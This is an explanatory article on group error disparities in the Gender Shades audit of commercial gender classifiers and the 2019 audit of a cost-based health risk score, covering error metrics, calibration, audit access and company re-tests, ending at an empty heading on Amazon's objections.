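# Group Error Disparities in Facial Analysis and in a Health Risk Algorithm: Gender Shades, the 2019 Health Care Audit and Their Effects on Evaluation

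## How errors are counted, and what an average hides

A prediction system uses some facts about a person to guess another: whether a borrower will repay a loan, whether a patient will fall seriously ill, or whether two photographs show the same face. All such systems make mistakes, but some make them far more often for one group of people than for others, and a single overall accuracy figure does not show this difference. Two audits, meaning systematic tests by people who had not built the systems, brought the problem into public debate. *Gender Shades* (Buolamwini and Gebru, 2018) measured how often commercial software misjudged the gender of a photographed face. *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm* (Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues, 2019) examined a score that American health systems use to select patients for extra care. Both audits use fairly simple statistics, and much of the later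 debate about them is about which errors to count, and among which people.

### Labels, proxies and thresholds

Developers build most of these systems with supervised learning. They gather past cases, each with inputs and a recorded outcome, called the label. For a gender classifier, the input is a photograph and the label is the word "female" or "male" that somebody attached. For a health score, the inputs might be one year of insurance claims and the label something that happened to the patient the following year. A learning algorithm adjusts a formula until its outputs match the labels as closely as possible across all the examples. Developers then apply the formula to new people, whose outcomes they do not yet know.

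If one group supplies a twentieth of the cases, a change to the formula can lower the average error across all the examples while increasing that group's errors. A slight improvement for everyone else can outweigh the harm because they supply far more of the cases.

The formula also reproduces whatever the label measures. Developers often cannot observe the thing they care about, so they use a measurable stand-in, called a proxy. For example, no database records how much care a person needs, so they might use what the person's care cost. Obermeyer and colleagues describe this choice as turning a vague concept into a concrete variable, and call it perhaps the most important decision in building a prediction algorithm. *Fairness and Machine Learning*, a textbook by Barocas, Hardt and Narayanan, argues in its chapter *Classification* that if people cannot agree on an adequate outcome to predict,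 the right course may be to stop using supervised learning for that purpose.

A model may still be able to infer race or gender after they are deleted from its inputs. The chapter gives the example of visits to pinterest.com, which at the time of writing had a slight statistical association with being female in the United States. One such clue is almost useless for predicting gender, but a model can combine many of them from a browsing history to predict it fairly well.

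The formula usually produces a score, such as an estimated probability, and somebody has to set a threshold to turn the score into a decision. The system declares a match or selects the patient only if the score is above the threshold. Where the threshold belongs depends on how much harm each kind of mistake does. Suppose that selecting a person needlessly does harm *a* and that missing a person who should have been selected does harm *b*. If the probability that this person should be selected is *r*, then selecting them has an expected harm of (1 − *r*)*a* and passing over them has an expected harm of *rb*. Selecting therefore does less expected harm whenever *r* is greater than *a*/(*a* + *b*). This threshold is one half if the two harms are equal, and one tenth if missing a patient is nine times as bad as selecting one needlessly.

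Moving a threshold reduces one kind of error but increases the other. In *Face Recognition Vendor Test (FRVT) Performance of Automated Gender Classification Algorithms*, a report from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), Ngan and Grother (2015) considered software that guards a women-only area. To be 99% sure that a person let in was a woman, the operator would have to accept that the software wrongly rejected 10% of women. The three products that Buolamwini and Gebru tested, however, returned a final answer at a threshold the vendor had picked, so buyers could not choose a different balance of errors.

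A threshold can also be set by rank. In the health system that Obermeyer and colleagues studied, patients with scores above the 97th percentile automatically became candidates for the extra-care programme. Under such a rule, a score that is too high for one patient can push another below the threshold.

### Two kinds of error

A false positive is a wrong "yes" and a false negative is a wrong "no". The invented figures below are for a score used to select patients for extra care, with the aim of reaching those who will fall seriously ill. Of the 1,000 patients, 900 are in group A and 100 are in group B.

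| | All | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fell ill, selected | 80 | 75 | 5 |
| Fell ill, not selected (false negatives) | 20 | 5 | 15 |
| Stayed well, selected (false positives) | 30 | 15 | 15 |
| Stayed well, not selected | 870 | 805 | 65 |
| **Total** | 1,000 | 900 | 100 |
| **Accuracy** | 95% | 98% | 70% |

The first column shows that the system got 950 of 1,000 patients right, so its maker could truthfully advertise it as 95% accurate. But 30 of its 50 mistakes were in group B, which made up only a tenth of the patients. Group B fares even worse when the two kinds of error are separated. The false negative rate is the share of people who fell ill whom the system missed. It was 5 out of 80 in group A, about 6%, and 15 out of 20 in group B, or 75%. Most of the people in group B who needed the programme therefore did not get it.

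Overall accuracy is the average of each group's accuracy, weighted by the group's share of the population. If a system were wrong about every member of a group that makes up 5% of the population and right about everyone else, its overall accuracy would still be 95%.

A useless system can also have high accuracy, even when no groups are being compared. A system that selected none of these patients would score 90%, since 900 of them stayed well. *Classification* makes the same point with a predictor that always answers "no fatal traffic accident next year", which would nearly always be right about any given person but would be useless for judging anyone's risk.

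An error rate is hard to interpret without knowing what it is a percentage of. The false positive rate divides the 30 needless selections by the 900 patients who stayed well, which gives about 3%. Dividing the same 30 by the 110 patients selected shows that about 27% of the selections were mistaken. Both figures are correct, but a reader who sees one of them labelled "error rate" can easily mistake it for the other.

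Disaggregated evaluation addresses the problem of a misleading average by reporting performance separately for each group as well as overall. Deciding how finely to divide is harder, because a group's error rate is itself an average. The 30 mistakes in group B might consist of 25 among its 50 women and 5 among its 50 men, which are error rates of 50% and 10%. Women of group B are an intersectional group, one defined by two attributes at once, and a table that compared only A with B, or only women with men, would not show their error rate. Dividing further also leaves fewer cases in each group. Only 20 people in group B fell ill, so one more missed patient would raise the false negative rate by five percentage points, and a tester would want many more cases before trusting the exact figure.

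### Three tasks that start from a photograph

Gender classification labels a face "male" or "female" without identifying the person. Ngan and Grother list its possible uses: advertising screens that adapt to whoever is walking past, counts of male and female shoppers, surveillance of areas reserved for one gender, and sorting large photograph collections. An error may only produce an ill-chosen advertisement, or it may lead a guard to stop a woman at the door of a women's facility. The list also includes speeding up a search for a particular person by checking only the men or only the women in a database. If the classifier assigns the wrong gender with high confidence, the search covers the wrong group.

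Face verification, or one-to-one matching, checks whether two photographs show the same person. Phones do it when they unlock, and border gates do it with passports. A false negative is usually a nuisance that a second attempt fixes, but a false positive lets in an impostor. Pangelinan, Krishnapriya and colleagues (2023), in *Exploring Causes of Demographic Variations In Face Recognition Accuracy*, recall that Apple's security guide for the iPhone X put the chance of a random person unlocking somebody's phone at about one in a million. That figure was an average, which can hide a higher rate in some groups, and some Chinese users soon reported that their phones opened for other people.

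Face identification, or one-to-many matching, searches a database for anyone who resembles the person in a photograph. Police use it to identify suspects. A false negative occurs when the search misses someone who is in the database. A false positive puts an incorrect match on a list of candidates for further scrutiny, as Patrick Grother explained when NIST published its 2019 study of demographic effects. The same announcement lists false accusations among the possible consequences.

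Face recognition, whether for verification or identification, commonly works by scoring the similarity of two photographs and comparing the score with a threshold. Operators tend to use one threshold for everybody. If the software gives pairs of strangers from one group higher similarity scores than pairs of strangers from another, the threshold will produce more false matches in the first group. NIST's *FRTE Demographics* page shows how to test for this. The testers set each algorithm's threshold so that 3 in 100,000 comparisons of different people give a false match overall, and then measure the false match rate for each region of birth, age group and sex.

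Large databases magnify such differences. Suppose the software falsely matches two strangers once in a million comparisons, and a search compares one person's face with those of 100,000 strangers. If the comparisons are independent, the chance of at least one false match is 1 − (1 − 1/1,000,000)^100,000, or roughly 10%. If the false match rate within a group is ten times as high, the chance is about 63% when a member is searched against 100,000 others from that group. This calculation applies only to software that searches by making every comparison in turn. NIST notes that some products work differently and need separate tests.

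Public discussion has often confused face recognition with face analysis. *Gender Shades* tested only gender classification, yet one headline about it read "Facial Recognition Is Accurate, if You're a White Guy", and Pangelinan and colleagues complain that the coverage in general failed to make the distinction. Buolamwini and Gebru had written that further work was needed to show whether the gaps persisted in other tasks. NIST later divided its testing programme into face recognition and face analysis in order "to bring clarity", according to its *Face Technology Evaluations* page, and now files its 2015 gender report under face analysis.

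### Calibration across groups

Error rates describe decisions. Calibration is a property of the score itself, before anyone applies a threshold. A score is calibrated across groups if, at the same score, members of different groups have the same average outcome. Here is one that fails:

- Group A: of 100 patients with a score of 30, 30 fall ill.
- Group B: of 100 patients with a score of 30, 45 fall ill.

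A programme that admits everyone with a score of 40 or more rejects all 200 patients. But the patients in group B are falling ill at a rate that would have qualified them if the score had reflected it.

Calibration describes groups of people with the same score and guarantees nothing about any one patient. It also depends on which outcome the tester checks. *Classification* reports that ordinary training, with no special effort at fairness, often yields a score that is close to calibrated for each group, and illustrates this with a model of income built from US census data for California, Texas and Florida. But that calibration is against the label, and it offers weak reassurance if the label is a poor proxy. Obermeyer and colleagues therefore checked the health score against patients' illness as well as their costs. They chose calibration from several possible tests of bias, noting that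 a score cannot always pass all of them at once.

### Audits from outside and from inside

An auditor's access to a system limits what they can find out. With black-box access, an auditor can only send inputs to the system and read its outputs. Buolamwini and Gebru worked this way. The documentation gave little detail about the vendors' methods and none about their training data, so Buolamwini and Gebru assembled their own photographs and compared the software's outputs with labels they had prepared.

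*From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) defends black-box access as the minimum an auditor should have. Repeated queries are easy to run, and they show how the actual system behaves, whatever its internal design. Casper, Ezell and colleagues (2024), in *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits*, argue for broader access. White-box access lets an auditor inspect a model's internal workings. "Outside-the-box" access, their term for access to training data, documentation and internal test results, lets an auditor examine how developers built the system.

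The difference matters most when an auditor wants to know why a disparity exists. Obermeyer and colleagues argue that outside researchers can document a disparity but can only guess at its cause without the training data and the objective (the quantity the developers set the algorithm to predict). Their own audit had the score's inputs and outputs, its objective, and records of what later happened to patients. An outsider probably could not have done the same work, because checking a health score takes medical records, whereas anyone can collect photographs of public figures and submit them to a website.

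The two audits also differ in how directly the errors they measured could harm people. Joy Buolamwini, of the MIT Media Lab, and Timnit Gebru, then at Microsoft Research, tested gender classifiers from Microsoft, IBM and the Chinese company Face++, and found the highest error rates among darker-skinned women. Misclassifying someone's gender seldom does serious harm, but Buolamwini and Gebru were concerned about facial analysis software more broadly. US police face recognition networks already included at least 117 million Americans, and a wrong match could lead to a false accusation. In the health audit, the score itself was used to help decide who got extra care. Ziad Obermeyer and three colleagues found that Black patients were sicker than White patients with the same score, because the algorithm predicted cost. Patients with high scores could get dedicated nurses and extra primary care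 appointments, which were too expensive to offer to everyone. By industry estimates, health organisations applied tools of this class to roughly 200 million people in the United States each year, many of whom did not know that an algorithm was ranking them.

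## Gender Shades: testing three commercial gender classifiers

Joy Buolamwini came to the subject through an art project. As a graduate student at the MIT Media Lab, she was building Upbeat Walls, an installation that used a commercial face-tracking program to let people steer coloured patterns across a wall by moving their heads. According to MIT News' *Study finds gender and skin-type bias in commercial artificial-intelligence systems*, the program was so unreliable for darker-skinned users that a lighter-skinned member of the team had to demonstrate the piece in public. Buolamwini, who is Black, then ran photographs of herself through other companies' software. Some programs found no face, and others labelled her male.

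A few failures on one person's photographs could have been chance. To measure an error rate for darker-skinned women, Joy Buolamwini needed a large set of faces that included enough of them, and the standard test collections had too few.

### Who was in the existing benchmarks

Developers compare face software by running it on a benchmark, a fixed set of photographs with known answers. One of the best known, Labeled Faces in the Wild, consists of celebrity photographs that an earlier estimate put at 77.5% male and 83.5% White. One face recognition system had scored 97.35% on it, with no breakdown by race or gender. Buolamwini and Gebru doubted that such a score was a good measure of accuracy for people the collection barely included.

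Buolamwini and Gebru examined two newer benchmarks in detail. IJB-A, which NIST released in 2015, held photographs of 500 public figures, and its makers had aimed for geographic diversity. Adience, built for testing gender and age classification, held photographs of 2,284 people from the picture-sharing site Flickr. One of the researchers assigned a skin type to one photograph of each person, which was possible for everyone in IJB-A and for 2,194 people in Adience. Lighter-skinned people made up 79.6% of IJB-A and 86.2% of Adience. The table adds gender and compares both benchmarks with the one Buolamwini and Gebru later built.

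| Benchmark | Darker-skinned women | Darker-skinned men | Lighter-skinned women | Lighter-skinned men |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IJB-A | 4.4% | 16.0% | 20.2% | 59.4% |
| Adience | 7.4% | 6.4% | 44.6% | 41.6% |
| Pilot Parliaments Benchmark | 21.3% | 25.0% | 23.3% | 30.3% |

IJB-A includes 22 darker-skinned women, 4.4% of its subjects. Adience has about as many women as men, but it includes few darker-skinned people of either gender.

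Buolamwini's master's thesis (2017), an earlier version of the same project, suggests how the gaps arose. Public figures are mostly men, and the international press photographs some countries' public figures far more than others'. Adience depended on who used Flickr and on the face detection software used to select the images. If the detector tended to miss darker faces, the people it missed would have been left out of the collection, and nobody testing software on it would have noticed.

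Earlier studies of gender classification had a similar gap. Ngan and Grother's 2015 tests for NIST used country of origin as a proxy for ethnicity, but none of their ten locations was in Africa or the Caribbean. Another team concluded that ethnicity made no difference, but they had sorted people into only two groups, "Caucasian" and "non-Caucasian".

### Building the Pilot Parliaments Benchmark

Buolamwini and Gebru collected portraits of 1,270 members of parliament: 437 from South Africa, 149 from Senegal, 75 from Rwanda, 349 from Sweden, 197 from Finland and 63 from Iceland. Parliamentarians are public figures with known names, and governments post their portraits online under permissive licences. All six countries ranked high in the world for women's share of seats, with Rwanda first at about 61%. Choosing three African and three Nordic parliaments also brought in people from both ends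 of the range of human skin colour.

*Gender Shades* classified people by skin type rather than race. Gebru (2019), in *Race and Gender*, explains that racial categories change with time and place, and cites research suggesting that inequalities linked to skin tone among African Americans can rival those between Black and White Americans. There was also a technical reason for the choice, since cameras record light reflected from skin and their default settings often expose lighter skin better than darker skin. A benchmark could include many people who identify as Black and still contain few with very dark skin, especially if it drew on celebrities.

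Buolamwini and Gebru labeled skin type using the Fitzpatrick scale, which dermatologists developed to judge how skin responds to ultraviolet light. It runs from type I, pale skin that burns easily and never tans, to type VI, very dark skin that never burns. Three of the six types can describe people whom others perceive as White, so the scale makes finer distinctions among light skins than among dark ones. Its descriptions are also a poor fit for people of Asian origin with fair skin and dark eyes, according to the thesis. The two researchers accepted these faults because the scale had a scientific basis and, to their knowledge, nobody had yet used it to label a gender classification benchmark.

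Three annotators, including both researchers, labelled each portrait, and a board-certified surgical dermatologist, Helen Raynham, then set the definitive skin type. A Fitzpatrick assessment normally uses a questionnaire and an instrument that measures reflected light. Even a specialist working from photographs could easily be off by one type. Partly for this reason, the published analysis combines types I to III as "lighter" and IV to VI as "darker", so a portrait mislabelled as VI instead of V stays in the same group.

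A mistake between types III and IV would still move a person from one group to the other. In the thesis, a single annotator without dermatological training labelled only 54 people as type IV and 163 as type III. These labels differ a little from the final ones, but they suggest that the other 1,053 people, or 83% of the benchmark, were at least one full type away from the boundary. Mistakes between III and IV could have shifted the results slightly, but hardly enough to produce a large gap.

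The annotators also labeled each person "female" or "male" based on their name, title (such as Mr or Ms), and appearance in the photograph.

### Running the test

In April and May 2017 Buolamwini and Gebru sent the portraits to three online services: Microsoft's Face API, IBM's Watson Visual Recognition and Face++. An API lets one program use another, so the developer of an app, such as one for sorting photos, could send in a picture and receive a description of the face. According to the thesis, the researchers ran the services "out of the box" because a developer in a hurry might never change the default settings.

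Buolamwini and Gebru chose Microsoft and IBM because both were large sellers of machine learning services. They included Face++ to see whether gender classification followed a pattern that earlier research had found in face recognition, where systems from Western countries tended to do better on Western faces and systems from East Asia on East Asian ones. The Pilot Parliaments Benchmark was poorly suited to testing this because it contained no Asian parliament.

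None of the three companies' documentation gave accuracy figures on an existing gender benchmark. Microsoft warned that its results "may not always be 100% precise", and Face++ disclaimed any warranty of accuracy. Customers had no way of knowing how often to expect mistakes or which groups of people were more likely to be misclassified.

### The error rates

These are the percentages of each group that the software assigned to the wrong gender, as Buolamwini and Gebru published them:

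| Company | Darker-skinned women | Darker-skinned men | Lighter-skinned women | Lighter-skinned men | Everyone |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft | 20.8% | 6.0% | 1.7% | 0.0% | 6.3% |
| Face++ | 34.5% | 0.7% | 6.0% | 0.8% | 10.0% |
| IBM | 34.7% | 12.0% | 7.1% | 0.3% | 12.1% |

All three classifiers did worst on darker-skinned women, by a wide margin. Guessing by coin toss would get half of these faces wrong, so an error rate above one third is very poor for a commercial product. For women with the darkest skin, type VI, MIT News reports error rates of 46.5% and 46.8% on two of the systems. The thesis reports 118 women of that type, so the uncertainty is about nine percentage points either way, which makes these results statistically indistinguishable from coin tossing.

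Apart from that shared weakness, the companies' errors differed. IBM's software did worse on darker skin for both genders. Face++ rarely misclassified men of either skin group, so nearly all its errors were on women. Its error rate was lowest for darker-skinned men, at 0.7% against 0.8% for lighter-skinned men, but the difference between roughly 2 errors in 318 people and 3 in 385 is too small to be meaningful.

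Women labelled as men also made up about three quarters of IBM's and Microsoft's errors, and nearly all of Face++'s. Software that tends to answer "male" will produce this pattern, and a vendor could correct some of it by moving the threshold, though the software would then label more men as women. No one can calculate how much this would have helped, because the services returned only final labels. A tendency to answer "male" also doesn't explain why Microsoft's software misclassified about one in five darker-skinned women but only about one in sixty lighter-skinned women, since the same threshold presumably applied to both groups.

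IBM's classifier also returned a confidence score with each label. Scores were close to 1 for lighter-skinned men and women but ranged down to about 0.75 for darker-skinned women. A developer could have used these scores to withhold doubtful labels, which would have reduced the number of wrong labels but left more darker-skinned women without one.

### Why gender and skin type had to be combined

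Gebru traces the decision to look at combined groups to the legal scholar Kimberlé Crenshaw, who coined the term intersectionality. Crenshaw often cites a 1976 lawsuit in which Emma DeGraffenreid and other Black women accused General Motors of discrimination. The company hired White women as secretaries and Black men for factory jobs. The judges reasoned that a company that hired both women and Black people could not be discriminating against Black women, and the plaintiffs lost.

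Comparing IBM's results by gender and skin type separately can hide a larger disparity between subgroups. In her thesis, Buolamwini borrowed a rule of thumb from US employment guidelines, under which a group's selection rate should be at least four fifths of the most favoured group's, and applied it to accuracy. On the published figures, IBM's software correctly classified 79.7% of women and 94.4% of men, a ratio of 84%. It correctly classified 77.6% of darker-skinned people and 96.8% of lighter-skinned people, a ratio of just over 80%. Both ratios meet the four-fifths threshold, but accuracy was 65.3% for darker-skinned women and 99.7% for lighter-skinned men, a ratio of about 65%.

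Buolamwini did not think the four-fifths rule was a good standard for this kind of software. A classifier that was right about 68% of one group and 70% of another would pass easily but be too inaccurate for any serious use. In her thesis, she argued for a minimum accuracy that every group must reach. The minimum and the groups to check would depend on what the software was for.

### The IBM result in numbers of people

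Buolamwini and Gebru published percentages, but the size of each group makes it possible to work back to approximate counts. For IBM they come out as follows. The last column gives a rough 95% confidence interval, the range of underlying error rates that would fit comfortably with the observed count if these people were a random sample. (The intervals use Wilson's method, which works better than the usual textbook formula when there are very few errors.)

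| Group | People | Wrong | Error rate | Rough 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Darker-skinned women | 271 | 94 | 34.7% | 29–41% |
| Darker-skinned men | 318 | 38 | 12.0% | 9–16% |
| Lighter-skinned women | 296 | 21 | 7.1% | 5–11% |
| Lighter-skinned men | 385 | 1 | 0.3% | 0–1.5% |
| **Everyone** | 1,270 | 154 | 12.1% | 10–14% |

The 154 mistakes among 1,270 people give the published overall error rate of 12.1%. Darker-skinned women were 21% of the people but accounted for 61% of the mistakes (94 of 154), while lighter-skinned men were 30% of the people and accounted for only one.

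Chance cannot plausibly explain why darker-skinned women have the highest error rate, since even the bottom of their interval, 29%, is far above the top of any other group's. The order of the two middle groups is much less certain because their intervals overlap. The ratio between the highest and lowest rates is more than a hundred to one, but it depends heavily on a single misclassified man. Had there been three, the ratio would have dropped to about 45, with almost no change in the gap in percentage points. Microsoft's 0.0% is also uncertain, since finding no errors among 385 men is compatible with a true rate of up to about 0.8%.

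These intervals account only for random sampling error. Members of parliament are not a random sample of their countries' populations, let alone of everyone with the same skin type, and no formula can correct for that.

The counts also show what the older benchmarks would have concealed. Suppose that IBM's software had exactly the same error rate for each group, but that the people came in the proportions of IJB-A. The overall error rate would then be

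0.044 × 34.7% + 0.160 × 12.0% + 0.202 × 7.1% + 0.594 × 0.3% ≈ 5.1%.

The software would be no better for anybody, yet its overall error rate would fall from 12.1% to about 5% because the test contained fewer of the people it failed on. Microsoft's would fall from 6.3% to about 2.2%. (IJB-A's photographs are more varied than official portraits, so real scores on it would differ. The calculation isolates the effect of the mix.)

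Publishing separate figures for each group would have helped only a little, because IJB-A has just 22 darker-skinned women. At IBM's error rate, the expected number of mistakes is about 8, which gives a 95% interval for the error rate of roughly 20% to 57%. A tester could have seen that the classifier did poorly on this group, but not how poorly. The corresponding interval for the Pilot Parliaments Benchmark is about a third as wide.

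### Misnamed rows and a doubtful figure

The original Gender Shades results table swaps the names of two rows, true positive rate and positive predictive value (PPV), relative to standard usage. In standard usage, the true positive rate for "female", also called recall, is the share of women whom the software labelled female. The PPV, also called precision, is the share of faces labelled female that were women.

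IBM's software labelled 452 of the 567 women correctly, and it also labelled 39 men as female, so it gave the answer "female" 491 times. This yields two percentages:

- 452 of the 567 women is 79.7%. This is the true positive rate, but the published table calls it "PPV".
- 452 of the 491 faces labelled female is 92.1%. This is the PPV, but the published table calls it "TPR", for true positive rate.

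The table's false positive rates are also affected. It gives IBM's rate for women as 14.8%, which is the share of faces labelled male that belonged to women (115 of 779). Under the usual definition, the rate would be the share of men labelled female, which was 5.5% (39 of 703).

The mistake is only in the naming. In their text Buolamwini and Gebru correctly interpret the "TPR" row as the chance that a face labelled female really is a woman's, and the thesis defines precision and recall in the usual way. The mistake doesn't affect the error rates, because each is 100% minus the share of a group that the software classified correctly. The error rate is also a better measure for this purpose than precision, which depends on how many men and women are in the test. Adding more photographs of men would change the precision for women but not the share of women misclassified.

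However, one of the published error rates looks wrong. The table gives Face++ an error rate of 6.0% on lighter-skinned women, or about 18 mistakes on 296 women. Adding the roughly 3 mistakes on lighter-skinned men makes 21 among 681 lighter-skinned people, or 3.1%, but the table lists 4.7% for this group. About 29 mistakes on lighter-skinned women, a rate of 9.8%, would fit both the 4.7% and the published overall rate of 10.0%. The thesis, which uses slightly different skin labels, reports 9.9% for lighter-skinned women. The true rate was probably just under 10%. Face++ was therefore worse for lighter-skinned women than most accounts of the study suggest, though darker-skinned women still had by far the highest error rate.

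### Was it the photographs?

Poorer photographs, rather than darker skin, could explain the results. Of the 589 darker-skinned people in the benchmark, about 570 were members of the three African parliaments, and most of the lighter-skinned people were Nordic. The European portraits tended to have higher resolution, and the portraits from Rwanda and Senegal varied more in pose and lighting.

Buolamwini and Gebru tested this by looking at South Africa alone. Its parliament had 346 darker-skinned and 91 lighter-skinned members, and its portraits were sharp and had the most consistent pose and lighting of the six. If differences between countries' photographs had caused the gap, it should have shrunk or vanished within this one country. The error rates were:

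| Company | Darker-skinned women | Darker-skinned men | Lighter-skinned women | Lighter-skinned men |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft | 23.8% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Face++ | 36.0% | 0.5% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| IBM | 33.1% | 5.7% | 0.0% | 1.6% |

The gap remained among the South African members, where all of Microsoft's errors were on darker-skinned women. This sample is smaller and includes only 27 lighter-skinned women. But if Microsoft's software had misclassified them at the 23.8% rate it had for darker-skinned women, the chance of its classifying all 27 correctly would have been less than one in a thousand.

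This is good evidence against the idea that the error gaps arose simply because some parliaments had worse photographers. Photographs may still have mattered somewhat for darker-skinned men. IBM's error rate for them was 12.0% across the whole benchmark but 5.7% in South Africa, and Microsoft's was 6.0% overall and zero in South Africa. In the thesis, IBM's software misclassified more than a fifth of the men from Senegal and Rwanda. Either the pictures from those two countries were harder to classify, or the men in them differed from South African members in some way that affected the software. Error rates for darker-skinned women were not similarly lower in South Africa.

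The check cannot separate the effect of skin tone from the effects of other traits that go with it. A camera may record less detail in a dark face than in a light one, even under identical lighting. Darker-skinned and lighter-skinned South African women may also differ on average in hairstyle, age, make-up or face shape. Buolamwini and Gebru concluded that the presence of more darker-skinned people explained the errors better than how the pictures were taken, but they added that darker skin alone might not be responsible, because it might go together with facial shapes or ways of presenting gender that were rare in the companies' training data.

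### What the audit did not measure

The classifiers returned only "male" or "female", and none of the companies' documents made clear whether these labels meant gender identity or biological sex. Buolamwini and Gebru labelled people by how others would perceive their gender, and called this binary reductionist. Their error rates therefore measure disagreement with perceived gender, and do not measure how the software treated transgender or non-binary people. Gebru thinks the harm to these groups could be severe, ranging from misgendering to public outing. She also questions whether the technology is useful enough to justify such risks, however accurate it becomes.

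Official portraits are easy material for a classifier because the subject faces the camera in steady light with a neutral expression or a smile. Buolamwini and Gebru called this "an optimistic sample" and expected more errors on everyday photographs. Error rates probably would rise, but the effect on the gap between groups is harder to predict. Poor lighting might widen it by hurting accuracy most for darker-skinned people, or narrow it by causing errors among lighter-skinned men, who had almost none on the portraits. The benchmark also included no children and no parliaments from Asia or the Americas.

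The benchmark could not test face recognition because it had only one photograph of each person, and so no two photographs of the same person to match. MIT News reported that the same types of bias probably affected other tasks, and Buolamwini argued there that the techniques behind gender classification are also used to find suspects and unlock phones. The audit did not measure bias in these other tasks.

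Outsiders can no longer rerun the original test. The Algorithmic Justice League, which Buolamwini founded, has stopped distributing the portraits because European data protection law now covers many of them. Its *Celebrating 5 Years of Gender Shades* announced that the League would release the companies' original responses instead, which would let others check the arithmetic but not run new software on the same faces. Some researchers have made substitutes, such as the close copy used in *Understanding Unequal Gender Classification Accuracy from Face Images* (2018), which consisted of portraits of parliamentarians from the same six countries with new skin labels.

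The largest gap in the evidence is what caused the differences in error rates. Buolamwini and Gebru suspected that the companies had trained their software on too few darker-skinned women, and the make-up of the public benchmarks made this plausible. But those benchmarks, IJB-A and Adience, were test sets, and nobody outside the companies knew what was in the training data. *Towards causal benchmarking of bias in face analysis algorithms* (2020) attributes to the two researchers the conjecture that changing only gender and skin colour would change the software's performance, which goes further than their own cautious wording about skin. A benchmark of real people cannot test that conjecture, because nobody can photograph the same person twice and change only their skin colour.

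Buolamwini's thesis also tested a fourth system, a free classifier from the research group behind the Adience collection. She had measured the make-up of Adience and found slightly more lighter-skinned women than lighter-skinned men. The classifier misjudged 31.3% of the lighter-skinned women and 0.3% of the lighter-skinned men, though the two rates should have been about equal if numbers in the training data were all that mattered. Buolamwini concluded that representation in training "may not be the only factor".

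The thesis also suggests that cues such as hair and jewellery may have played a part, since a classifier learns whatever distinguishes men from women in its training photographs. If most of the women in those photographs had long hair, it may treat short hair as a sign of a man, and then fail in countries where women commonly wear their hair short. The errors would then be caused by hairstyle, even though they fell mainly on darker-skinned women. Later experiments gave this kind of explanation some support. *Does Face Recognition Error Echo Gender Classification Error?* (2021) cites a follow-up study in which skin type by itself had very little effect on the result.

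## What the companies did, and the search for the cause

On 19 December 2017, Buolamwini and Gebru sent their paper, with the companies' names left out, to Microsoft, IBM and Megvii, the company behind Face++. Computer security researchers similarly tell a vendor about a flaw in its product first and publish after a fixed period, whether or not the vendor has acted. The public first heard of the results on 9 February 2018, when the New York Times reported them and named the companies.

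In a statement that Quartz quoted, IBM said it had been working on a more accurate service for nine months, and that its error rate for darker-skinned women had fallen to about 3.5% on a set of photographs modelled on the researchers' own. Ruchir Puri, chief architect of IBM's Watson, told MIT News that the new model used half a million images "with balanced types" and a different neural network.

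Microsoft first said it had already taken steps to improve accuracy. In June 2018 it announced that it had expanded its training and test data, begun collecting more photographs with skin tone, gender and age in mind, and improved the classifier. It claimed to have cut error rates by a factor of up to 20 for darker-skinned men and women, and by a factor of nine for all women. Megvii did not reply to the researchers.

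### The re-test

Joy Buolamwini and Inioluwa Deborah Raji, of the University of Toronto, checked these claims on 21 August 2018 by sending the same parliamentary portraits to the updated services. They also tested Amazon and Kairos, a small face recognition firm, neither of which the first audit had named (Raji and Buolamwini, 2019, *Actionable Auditing*). They chose Amazon because it was promoting its face recognition service, Rekognition, to police, and Kairos because it had publicly discussed the first audit.

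| Company | Darker-skinned women, May 2017 | Darker-skinned women, August 2018 | Everyone, August 2018 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft | 20.8% | 1.5% | 0.5% |
| Face++ | 34.5% | 4.1% | 1.6% |
| IBM | 34.7% | 17.0% | 4.4% |
| Kairos | not tested | 22.5% | 6.6% |
| Amazon | not tested | 31.4% | 8.7% |

Microsoft's error rate for darker-skinned women fell about fourteenfold, roughly as it had announced. Face++ improved by the most percentage points, although its owner had said nothing. All three companies still did worst on darker-skinned women. IBM's errors had become more concentrated in this group, which by a rough count accounted for 46 of the 56, or four fifths, up from three fifths in 2017. Amazon and Kairos made no errors on lighter-skinned men.

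Raji and Buolamwini left out any photograph in which the software found no face, which can make a product's error rate look slightly lower. Microsoft's exact error rate for darker-skinned women, 1.52%, is consistent with four mistakes among 263 or 264 faces. The benchmark contains 271 darker-skinned women, so the software probably failed to find a face in seven or eight of their photographs. Counting those as failures would raise the rate to about 4%.

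IBM's 17.0% is nearly five times the figure the company had published. Raji and Buolamwini traced the difference to confidence scores. IBM had counted only answers scored at 99% or higher, whereas the auditors accepted whichever label had the higher score. IBM's own researchers later got a result close to the auditors'. *Understanding Unequal Gender Classification Accuracy from Face Images* reports that the August 2018 version of Watson, run on the researchers' close copy of the benchmark with an ordinary cut-off of 0.5, misclassified 17.5% of darker-skinned women.

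### Did naming the companies work?

Raji and Buolamwini concluded that the first audit had motivated the three named companies to fix their products. They argued that naming several competitors at once puts pressure on each to keep up with the others. The release dates are consistent with this conclusion. IBM released its new version 66 days after the private notice, Microsoft after 189 days and Face++ after 190.

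The comparison with Amazon and Kairos is weaker evidence than it seems, because nobody had tested those two companies in 2017. Amazon's error rate for darker-skinned women could have been 33% then, in which case it had barely changed, or 60%, in which case it had fallen by more percentage points than IBM's without Amazon being named. A control group would need measurements at both dates, and preferably some assurance that the unnamed companies were otherwise similar. Raji and Buolamwini acknowledged that they could not conclude how fast the unnamed products had improved, but they still called the audit much more effective for the companies it had targeted.

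IBM began work on its new model in May or June 2017, eight or nine months before February 2018 and well before it received the paper. Puri said the model was not "specifically a response" to the paper, although IBM had also chosen to address Buolamwini's questions and her benchmark directly. The audit may have changed what IBM tested and when it released the product, but it is very unlikely to have prompted the project. All three companies received private notice before the publicity, so the effects of private notice and public naming can't be separated by date.

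The companies might also have tuned their software to the test, in which case better results on parliamentarians would overstate the improvement for everyone else. Buolamwini and Gebru had not released their portraits, but their paper explained how to collect them, and IBM had made its own version of the set. A later test on other photographs makes it unlikely that such tuning explains all of the improvement, at least for Microsoft.

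### Amazon's objections

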